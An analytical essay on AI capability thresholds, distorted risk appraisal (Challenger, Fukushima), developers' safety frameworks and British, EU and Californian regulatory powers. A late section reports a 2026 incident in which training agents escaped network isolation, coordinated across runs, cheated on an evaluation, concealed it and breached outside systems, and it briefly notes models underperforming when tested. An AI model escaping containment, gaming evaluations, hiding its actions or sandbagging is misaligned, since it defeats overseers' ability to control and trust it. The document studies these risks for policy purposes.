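Suppose a hypothetical plan has two stages, one with a 50 per cent chance of success and the other with a 1 per cent chance. It would succeed once in 200 attempts on average. Even if AI made the easier stage certain, the plan would succeed only once in 100 attempts. If AI instead raised the chance at the harder stage from 1 to 10 per cent, the plan would succeed once in 20 attempts. The authors think the hardest stages are still those that require physical work and practical skill, but they call this reassurance temporary because automation is starting to make some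 of that work easier. An attacker with several routes past a difficult stage also has a better chance than an estimate for one route would suggest.

Trials that compare people with and without AI come closest to measuring how much AI helps. In a RAND trial published in 2024, which used the models of that time, plans made with AI did not differ significantly in workability from plans made without it. In Anthropic's trials, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A model may also underperform if it recognises that it is being tested.

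Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a future biological threshold would look like. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each of the hardest stages, and the threshold would apply if their combined estimates showed, for instance, a doubled chance of success. Even this would not be a risk threshold, because a ratio does not give the absolute risk. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds far less risk than doubling a one-in-ten chance, and nobody knows which baseline is closer to the truth.

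### Speed as a substitute for harm

For AI that automates AI research, the authors propose a threshold on the speed of progress. A developer would cross it if AI progressed at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months. The authors did not try to estimate harm, because faster progress could worsen many risks at once, for example by giving defenders less time to prepare, and there is no precedent on which to base an estimate.

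They reached this by comparing the companies' wording. Anthropic's policy refers to double speed, which over a year produces one extra year of progress. OpenAI's refers to five times the speed for "several months". If "several" means three, that also produces one extra year, because three months at that speed produce fifteen months of progress, twelve more than usual. They chose OpenAI's version because it takes more advanced abilities to trigger, so every company should be able to accept it.

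The result is less strict than it appears. A developer that progressed at double speed for five years would make five extra years of progress without ever crossing the common threshold, though it could have met Anthropic's condition in the first year.

Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier rate, which they estimated from just two older models, was about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times. It was also faster than the doubling in Anthropic's own policy, but only for four and a half months, and it is unclear from the scores whether automation was the cause, because more computing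 power could have had the same effect. Anterola and colleagues think faster progress may deserve extra safeguards whatever the cause.

Anyone with the test scores and release dates can calculate speed. But this measure only detects an acceleration after it has happened, and a company could stay under the limit by delaying a release.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Several thresholds in the companies' policies depend on marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline, such as the tools already available. This is sensible because a chatbot that repeats what any library contains adds little danger. But the result depends on the baseline, and Koessler and colleagues point out that it is often unclear which one to use. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a system with the tools available in 2021. Its policy also considers what other developers have already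 released, a baseline that changes over time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent. A rule allows each new system to raise that chance by up to a tenth compared with the systems already on the market. Four companies each release three systems a year, and every system raises the chance by the full tenth.

| Systems released | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest system |
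|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | |
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.2 points |
| 16 | 4.6% | 0.4 points |
| 24 | 9.8% | 0.9 points |

After two years the risk is nearly ten times its original level, although no company has broken the rule. If the baseline were fixed at the original 1 per cent, the second system would have failed. A limit set in percentage points would slow the rise but not stop it. If each system could add 0.1 percentage points, the risk would reach 3.4 per cent after 24 releases.

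Companies have a fair argument for the moving baseline. If a rival already sells a system with the same dangerous ability, a company that holds back an equivalent one protects almost nobody and loses customers. But total risk can still rise when each company is right about this. Two companies about to release similar systems can each cite the other's planned release, so that neither counts the added risk.

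A fixed baseline prevents this drift but may put the whole burden on whichever company comes next. The baseline is also becoming harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will be difficult to find out how well attackers do without it, except by recruiting people for controlled trials. A regulator could judge each release by the risk it adds and also cap the total risk, which no single company can calculate.

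### Thresholds in use in 2026

OpenAI's cyber thresholds changed the company's actions at least twice in 2026. In April it classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, started a scheme for trusted users and published the test results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done better on the simulated network test, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. A company can restrict a model without such a threshold, but then outsiders cannot tell in advance when it will.

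On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical cyber level. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The designation therefore restricted access to some of the model's abilities but did not prevent its release. When Anterola and colleagues compared developers' policies in July, neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic had an equivalent level, so an equally capable model from either company would not have triggered the same response.

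The harm formula supports restricting access in this way, but at the authors' central estimate for Mythos Preview, it implies that the restrictions would have to remove about 98.5 per cent of the exposure. To check whether they do, an outsider would need data on how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often users get round the refusals and how well the company protects the model from theft.

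Anthropic's biological thresholds show how loose wording can make a threshold hard to apply. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1 because it could not rule this out, and in April 2026 it kept the same status for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It judged that neither of the two later models had crossed CB-2. But in its report on Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It also wrote that if the CB-2 wording is taken "at face value", many models already give "significant help" to people working on such weapons. Anthropic considered that reading too literal because it did not match the danger the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text.

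A threshold cannot serve as a design criterion if its author can set it aside because the literal meaning was not the intended one, since outsiders who read it cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold has this problem, although Anthropic may well be right about the danger and disclosed the problem itself. OpenAI's approach to GPT-5 is easier to follow. OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold for biology.

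People outside the companies agree on some of what should happen when a system crosses a threshold. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), most of the experts wanted a company to tell the public and the main affected parties when a system exceeds any threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should have to do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), whose contributors include several large Chinese technology companies, recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that operators remain able to take over from a system, return to an earlier version or shut it down. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries examined in the report had reasonably stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling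 deployment.

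## How interests distort an appraisal

An AI company that finds its own model has crossed a threshold has to pay for more safeguards or delay a release. It therefore has a reason to prefer the opposite finding, though that doesn't make the opposite finding wrong. Outsiders can't see the assessors' motives, but they can check whether the assessors:

- stated their assumptions;
- recorded the views of people who disagreed;
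- showed how uncertain their estimates are;
- left every result open, including the expensive ones.

An honest appraisal meets all four conditions but can still be wrong. It contains error if, for example, the laboratory that tests the town's river sometimes misreads its instruments, so that some readings are too high and others too low. In a distorted appraisal, the mistakes favour the result somebody wants. Suppose the company may repeat any test that its outflow fails, but nobody repeats a test that it passes. The record will make the river look cleaner than it is, even if the laboratory does every test carefully.

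Repeating only failed tests can greatly favour the company, even if nobody lies. If the outflow is over the limit and each test detects this 80 per cent of the time, a single test wrongly passes it 20 per cent of the time. If the company can repeat a failed test twice and keep any pass, the figure rises to 49 per cent. By contrast, the Reactor Safety Study understated its uncertainty, but its mistakes about the risk itself went in both directions.

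### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring seal in one of the two booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, contrasts two estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

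The higher estimate was based on nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA objected that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the shuttle did, it argued, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be, but either way NASA had ruled out a high risk without using the data.

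NASA also treated past success as proof of safety. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, but hot gas had damaged them on several flights, once to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry easily. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the crack shows that the engineers have misunderstood something.

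The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79 per cent chance of a record that good, and even at 1 in 35 the chance was about half. The record therefore gave almost no support to a figure of 1 in 100,000. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The rules for the main engines also became looser. The US aviation regulator lets an engine run for half as long as test engines have run without failure, and it counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA seems to have started from this rule. But after finding cracks in blades at 1,375 seconds, it set the limit for those blades at the same time, which left no margin. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, by which definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch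 them, but doubted that anyone knew this was always true.

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's final launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The commission that investigated the accident concluded that the managers did so to accommodate a major customer, and that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know the engineers had objected.

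Not every mistake that evening served somebody's interest, and one looks like plain error. Nobody at the meeting compared the damage on cold and warm flights, not even the engineers who opposed the launch, even though the comparison would have strengthened their case. All four flights with seals at 17°C or colder had shown damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights.

Feynman suggested that the managers had either exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming or sincerely believed their figure because they were out of touch with their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argued that people at NASA had gradually come to see damaged seals as normal while following the agency's own rules. If she is right, the problem is harder to fix, because penalties for lying have no effect on people who believe what they say.

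### Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant to withstand a tsunami 3.1 metres high, a figure based on a wave from Chile that reached a nearby port in 1960. An Investigation Committee set up by the Japanese government after the accident traced how the company revised this figure. In 2002 TEPCO increased it to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and raised the plant's emergency seawater pumps. The method covered only tsunamis with reliable records, which go back 300 or 400 years. The reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea.

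Government seismologists had also warned in 2002 that a large tsunami could start off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO tested this by taking a model of a tsunami that had started further north and moving its source to the sea off the plant. This produced a wave more than 15 metres high. A second calculation, based on research into a tsunami in the year 869, gave more than 9 metres.

The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that in July 2008 Sakae Muto, a senior manager in TEPCO's nuclear division, asked the engineering society to examine the estimate instead of ordering protective work. TEPCO gave its regulator results from its calculations in 2009 and again in March 2011. According to the Investigation Committee, the regulator did not ask for any specific measures either time. On 11 March 2011, days after the second report, a wave that TEPCO estimates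 at about 13 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO said in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* that the 2008 calculation was a voluntary trial with a borrowed model, because no such tsunami had ever originated off Fukushima. This objection has some merit, since a model can give an alarming answer from an arbitrary assumption. But as the Investigation Committee pointed out, written records cover few tsunamis, and one large wave could disable many safety systems at once.

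Asking for a second opinion is not dishonest in itself, but TEPCO did nothing to protect the plant while it waited. It could have put a spare generator on higher ground or made the electrical rooms watertight for much less than the cost of a sea wall, just as the town could rent a filter until its study was finished.

The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), from a separate parliamentary inquiry, was harsher. It calls the accident "manmade" and blames collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government. It describes how TEPCO used alternative studies and lobbying to delay action. TEPCO cited a biased probability calculation as evidence that a large tsunami was unlikely, but also argued that probability calculations were too uncertain to justify new defences. The regulator, which belonged to the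 ministry that promoted nuclear power, told power companies they need not plan for a total loss of electricity, then asked them to write the justification. A later review by the International House of Japan (2026) quotes the inquiry's finding of a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO".

Courts have disagreed about the executives. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court called Muto's delay extremely irrational, according to The Asahi Shimbun. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and a colleague on criminal charges because it considered a tsunami of that size unforeseeable, Newsday reports. Three months later, a higher court in Tokyo reversed the 2022 decision. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the judge thought TEPCO should have respected the seismologists' assessment but did not consider it a sufficient basis for urgent construction. The rulings concern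 what the law required of the executives and do not show that TEPCO would have treated a reassuring estimate the same way.

Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima accident, blamed the disaster on Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. American managers behaved in much the same way before the Challenger accident, which is a good reason to doubt his explanation.

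### Who pays for bad news

At NASA and TEPCO, a high risk estimate would have hurt the people who made it or their employers. NASA would have had to delay flights. The National Diet of Japan found that TEPCO feared new rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The Investigation Committee also noted that people may take a safety improvement as an admission that the plant was unsafe before.

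Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year. A manager who stays for five years has a 99.5 per cent chance of leaving before it happens, but the cost of a safeguard appears in this year's budget. Suppose also that the accident would do £10 billion of damage and the company is worth £1 billion. A safeguard that costs £3 million a year and removes the risk saves society an expected £10 million a year. It saves the owners only £1 million, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. The owners are better off without the safeguard even if everyone estimates the risk correctly, but a low estimate makes going without it easier to defend.

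### Reasons to exaggerate

Some people gain from a high estimate of a risk. Researchers may find it easier to get grants for studying a serious danger, and campaigners and journalists get more attention. In the years before 1961, US Air Force intelligence argued for higher estimates of Soviet long-range missiles than other agencies did, and the Air Force stood to receive much of the money for American ones. In September 1961, using better satellite photographs, the agencies cut their joint estimate of Soviet launchers from 50–100 to 10–25.

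A company may also exaggerate a danger to win rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction to hold back open-source competitors. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made a similar charge against Anthropic in 2025. Talk of dangerous abilities can also serve as advertising.

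There is some evidence that interests distort appraisals of risk. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have been sensible caution, but it also brought OpenAI a great deal of publicity. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to require licences for the most capable models, which would have been easier for OpenAI to obtain than for a new company.

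The evidence against the claim that AI companies stress risks to win rules that hold back smaller competitors is at least as good as the evidence for it. OpenAI lobbied to soften the EU's AI law and opposed California's 2024 bill on frontier AI, which suggests it did not want strict rules. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, but that law's main duties apply to large developers, including Anthropic, and not to small ones. Many scientists with no AI product to sell share the companies' concerns, although they too may want funding.

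A company may well overstate one danger and understate another. It loses little by warning that AI might one day threaten humanity, but it could lose a great deal by reporting that the model it plans to sell next month has failed a safety test. Outsiders should therefore expect exaggeration mainly in general warnings, and understatement in findings that would oblige the company to act.

A motive for giving a warning does not show that the warning is false. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported international limits from 1986 and was well placed to sell the substitutes, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer.

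### How developers' frameworks score

By 2025, twelve AI companies had published frameworks describing how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The table shows the median score and the score a company would get if it adopted the group's best practice on every criterion.

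| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Estimating risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Making and overseeing decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

None of the twelve companies scored above 10 per cent for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk, and all scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

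These scores measure what the companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and it comes from earlier work by SaferAI, the organisation that carried out the evaluation. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third, and they published their reasons for every score. Low scores do not prove distortion, since AI risk management is new, but they do mean that it would be hard to detect by outsiders, who cannot tell whether a company has relaxed a limit it never stated.

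xAI's handling of its capability thresholds resembles the case of NASA's turbine blades. The company's draft framework contained specific thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework that omitted them. xAI may have had a technical reason for the change. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in the companies' frameworks appear to have weakened over time without a clear justification.

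### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's high score was for its May 2025 policy. In February 2026 it replaced that policy and removed a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

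That argument may be correct, and no company can solve the problem alone. But any company in a race can use the same argument, whatever its tests show. Anthropic could make its argument easier to check by saying in advance how it would measure a significant lead and who would decide whether it had one.

Dropping the pledge has mixed effects on the honesty of Anthropic's appraisals. Under the pledge, a finding of unacceptable risk could have halted the company's main business, which put pressure on its assessors to find every model safe. They can now report a high risk with less harm to the business, but the finding is also less likely to change what Anthropic does. Openly dropping a pledge is at least better than keeping it and quietly reinterpreting the tests.

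### What staff told MPs

The former employees who gave evidence to the House of Commons committee in October 2026 questioned the industry's safety culture. According to SCL, they said commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. People who resign over safety are not typical employees, and some may have grievances, but their claims about contracts are easier to verify than their impressions of a culture. In 2024 OpenAI admitted that its exit documents had allowed it to cancel departing employees' equity. It said it had never done so, and removed the provision after journalists reported that departing staff had to promise not to criticise the company.

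The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. They can also argue that only they have the knowledge an appraisal needs, because their engineers built the systems, know how to test them, and hold results that would be dangerous to publish. The Investigation Committee accepted a similar argument about reactors, saying that the knowledge needed for safety is found at the plant and that operators must run their own safety programmes. But it added that a private company also has to make a profit, so nobody can be sure it will give safety measures the right priority. The developers' knowledge is a good reason for them to run tests and supply evidence, but it does not entitle them to set the limit or to be the only judges of the results.

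### Which remedy fixes what

Separate funding helps when assessors lose money by reporting a high risk. It was not enough in Japan, where the nuclear regulator's budget was independent of TEPCO but the regulator belonged to a ministry that wanted more nuclear power. The regulator also lacked expertise. The National Diet of Japan therefore wanted a new regulator with better-qualified staff and independence from power companies, politicians and those promoting nuclear power.

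Adversarial review is better at exposing weak arguments and hidden assumptions, and it also counters exaggeration. Feynman found a good example at NASA, where an independent group tested the shuttle's software the way a customer looking for faults would. The group had found serious errors only about six times, and each time the programmers studied how the mistake had happened. Some managers then suggested cutting the tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history, which again treated past success as proof of safety.

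Publishing dissent helps objections reach the people who decide. If Thiokol's engineers had been able to attach a written objection to the launch papers, the officials in charge would at least have seen it. American intelligence agencies recorded their disagreements about Soviet missiles in footnotes, so readers could see which agency favoured which estimate. But officials can still ignore a published objection, and employees may be too afraid to sign one.

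Protected disclosure usually comes late, because an employee has to notice a problem, fail to get it fixed and then take a personal risk. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, a former General Electric inspector, told the Japanese government that TEPCO had concealed cracks at Fukushima Daiichi. Officials passed his name to TEPCO, and the public did not learn about the falsified records until 2002.

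## What an appraisal requires of institutions

Japan already had safety rules for reactor parts when Kei Sugaoka reported cracks at Fukushima Daiichi, but the rules alone had not revealed the cracks. A limit on a machine works only if institutions can find out whether people are following it and can act if they aren't.

Suppose a government forbids the release of any AI system that gives novices significant help with a biological weapon. Someone outside the company must be able to test the system and check the company's claims about its safeguards before the public gets access. Tests miss things, so the company must also report problems that emerge after release, and someone must have the power to withdraw the system. If people can download the system, nobody can withdraw it, so the checks before release must be stricter. Some harm will happen anyway, and the victims will need compensation.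 The company could break any of these rules without outsiders noticing, so its employees must be free to speak.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew up a similar list in November 2026 by asking what Britain lacks. The ten gaps it identified cover all these powers, as well as limits that ministers have yet to define and controls on what companies do with a system before release. The table pairs each gap with the finding that most directly explains it and draws partly on SCL's summary.

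| Gap | Finding | Power or duty proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Companies apply different safety thresholds | Ministers decide which risks to accept |
| Access | The AI Security Institute sees models only if developers cooperate | A legal right of access |
| Verification | Companies judge whether their own systems are safe enough | A regulator can require independent checks |
| Training and testing | AI agents have broken out of test environments | The regulator can pause high-risk training and tests |
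| Evidence before release | Developers promise not to release unsafe models, but no British law makes them prove safety first | Safety assessments, open to independent scrutiny, before deployment |
| Incidents | Reporting arrangements are fragmented | Mandatory reports of incidents and near misses |
| Stopping | Nothing guarantees action when official and company assessments differ | The regulator can delay or prohibit a release, or suspend a service |
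| Irreversible release | Nobody can reliably recall some models once people have copied them | Stronger safeguards for such releases |
| Liability | Responsibility along the supply chain is unclear | Clear responsibility and routes to compensation |
| Whistleblowers | Contracts, money and commercial pressure discourage staff from speaking | Protected channels for raising concerns |

### What the powers have to include

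Access lets outsiders run their own tests on a model, but someone has to inspect the company to verify how well it guards the model against theft or how quickly staff respond to an alarm. Outsiders also need a right of access that continues after they report a bad result. An institute that depends on invitations may hesitate to publish a finding if it might not be invited back.

Incident reports are most useful when one body receives them all. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous fault appears in one training run in 1,000, and that ten developers each do 200 runs a year. A developer who sees the fault only once might dismiss it as a fluke, and any one developer has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it at least twice in a year. A body that receives reports from all ten has about a 60 per cent chance.

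Companies will report less if each report exposes them to a fine or a lawsuit. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for a reported violation if it was unintentional and caused no accident. An AI regulator could treat near misses the same way and still punish companies that hide them.

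The power to stop is harder for one country to use. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the British government rejected a "kill switch" for AI emergencies, and argues that such a measure needs international agreement to work. That is true for a model on American servers, since a British order could cut off British customers but leave the model running. The argument is weaker against the committee's proposal, which includes suspending services and pausing tests, because the regulator could enforce either inside Britain. The regulator would also need a plan for those who depend on a service, because a hospital that loses its AI system without warning may harm patients.

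Nobody can suspend a model that people have downloaded. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would help criminals do £50 million of damage a month. If it runs only on the developer's servers and the developer withdraws it after a month, the expected damage is £5 million. If people download it and use it for five years, the expected damage is £300 million. A £20 million test that was certain to find the flaw would cost more than it saved in the first case, but would save fifteen times its cost in the second. The testers should also try the model with its safeguards removed, because some of the people who download it will remove them.

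Liability covers harms that the rules failed to anticipate, but victims have to prove their case. Someone who loses her savings to a fraudulent email may be unable to show which of five AI systems wrote it. Courts also have little practice deciding what counts as reasonable care by an AI developer. And a company can't pay damages greater than its own worth. Compulsory insurance would increase the amount available to victims and give insurers a reason to inspect the companies they cover.

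Whistleblowers need a safe place to report as well as protection from dismissal. Sugaoka took his concern to the right department, and it exposed him. A law could make it an offence for officials to reveal a source's name, and could cancel any contract that forbids staff to talk to the regulator.

### The safety case

A developer that must give evidence before release also has to explain what the evidence proves. One established way to do this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

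Suppose a company wants to test how well its AI agents can hack. Its safety case might have these parts:

- The claim is that the agents cannot affect any computer outside the test network.
- The argument is that they could do so only by leaving the network, gaining access rights elsewhere and going unnoticed, and that a separate safeguard prevents each of these.
- The evidence includes the results of a hired team's attempts to leave the network, a list of the access rights the agents can reach, and the time staff took to stop a practice escape.
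- The challenge comes from outsiders who look for ways in which all the evidence could be true and the claim false. They might ask whether one mistake could disable two of the safeguards, or whether anyone ran the practice escape at three in the morning.

An appraisal should include the argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues cite a published template that omits this step and treats evidence as directly supporting the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A low score on a hacking test supports that claim only if the test resembles real attacks, the model performed as well as it could, and adding tools would not make it more capable. Critics can dispute each of these assumptions once the developer has written it down.

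*Clear, Compelling Arguments* mainly criticizes researchers working on safety cases for AI, and the developers who have adopted their work, for concentrating on the decision to release a system and arguing that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when design begins and update it until the system is retired. They trust an aircraft because of careful decisions at every stage, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also object to writing separate cases for each stage, since a choice made in training can cause a failure in use.

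They are probably right about timing, but the comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers know how a wing breaks and can explain why a thicker part prevents it. AI developers often can't explain why a training method produced a particular behaviour, so a case started earlier would still have weak steps in the middle of its argument.

Long use of safety cases does not guarantee good arguments either. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the aircraft's safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. Feakins and colleagues call this kind of box-ticking "paper safety". The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly worries that writing a case for safety distorts people's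 thinking, and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Independent reviewers reduce this danger if they can reject the case.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI's wider plan for national regulation included independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop. Requiring the safety case during training would resolve the complaint about timing. It would also cover accidents before release, such as the one at OpenAI that summer.

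### The breach of Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing in cybersecurity got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, and no human directed the individual steps. This account comes from the page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (UN News, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

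The tests were part of a risk appraisal. They depended on the agents being contained and on each run being separate from the others, and neither condition held.

Separating agents matters for the same reason as separating the reactor's two pumps. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a way to escape. The chance that at least one finds it is about 11 per cent, whether or not they can communicate. Without communication, probably only one would escape, but with it, the first may tell all the others, which would make the average number of escaped agents more than 1,000 times higher.

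The safeguards also failed together. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN brief's list of failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". A reviewer who assumed these four safeguards were independent would have thought the test much safer than it was.

Both companies published accounts, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out its own investigation. METR has no legal power to demand a company's records, so a less willing developer could have refused to share them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A duty to report incidents would not have helped during those four days, because OpenAI did not yet know it had an incident to report. Regulators would therefore need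 to check a company's monitoring as well as its reports.

In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons from the incident. The immediate one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as AI abilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it warned that stopping this incident does not show that people could stop more capable agents. Its brief offers options rather than recommendations, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity.

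The panel went further when it said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The incident only partly supports this claim. If OpenAI neglected basic precautions, the breach shows what happens without them but is weaker evidence of whether they would have worked. The second lesson supports the claim better, because an agent that understands a safeguard, like a criminal but unlike the sea, can plan around it.

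Some researchers reject the panel's emphasis on the breach as a technical failure of the model because they think it excuses the company. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the system did what its developer had built it to do. They say OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They want the company held liable, which would not depend on disputed forecasts of catastrophe. They also object to treating the agents' written output as the record of a humanlike mind, as in the statement that some agents "willingly" gave up a reward for the group.

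Tucker and colleagues are right that the text an agent produces is poor evidence of a motive, but the record of what the agents did to other people's computers does not depend on how we interpret that text. The two explanations are also compatible, since the panel wrote that goal-directed behaviour follows from corporate choices about training and deployment. Liability would give OpenAI a stronger reason to prevent another breach, but its engineers would still have to work out how, which is the question the panel studied. A lawsuit is also a better remedy for damaged servers than for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to pay.

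OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and tightened its controls. These first changes were evidently not enough, because on 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network restriction. This time the company caught the problem itself. It stopped the run and then paused other work with its most capable models.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more power than the other laws compared here. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, in force since January, relies mainly on disclosure. Britain has no equivalent law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* found that British regulators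 can neither test AI systems before release nor block a release.

| Power | European Union | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The Commission can demand access to a model | None | Only if the developer agrees |
| Verification | The Commission can appoint outside experts | Developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any | Not required |
| Evidence before release | Developers must test models that pose systemic risks and document the results | Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment | Not required |
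| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Not required of AI developers |
| Power to stop | The Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, but fines of up to $1 million per violation | None before release |
| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act | The law protects staff who work on assessing or managing safety risks | Insufficient protection, according to MPs |

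New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law lets officials halt a training run.

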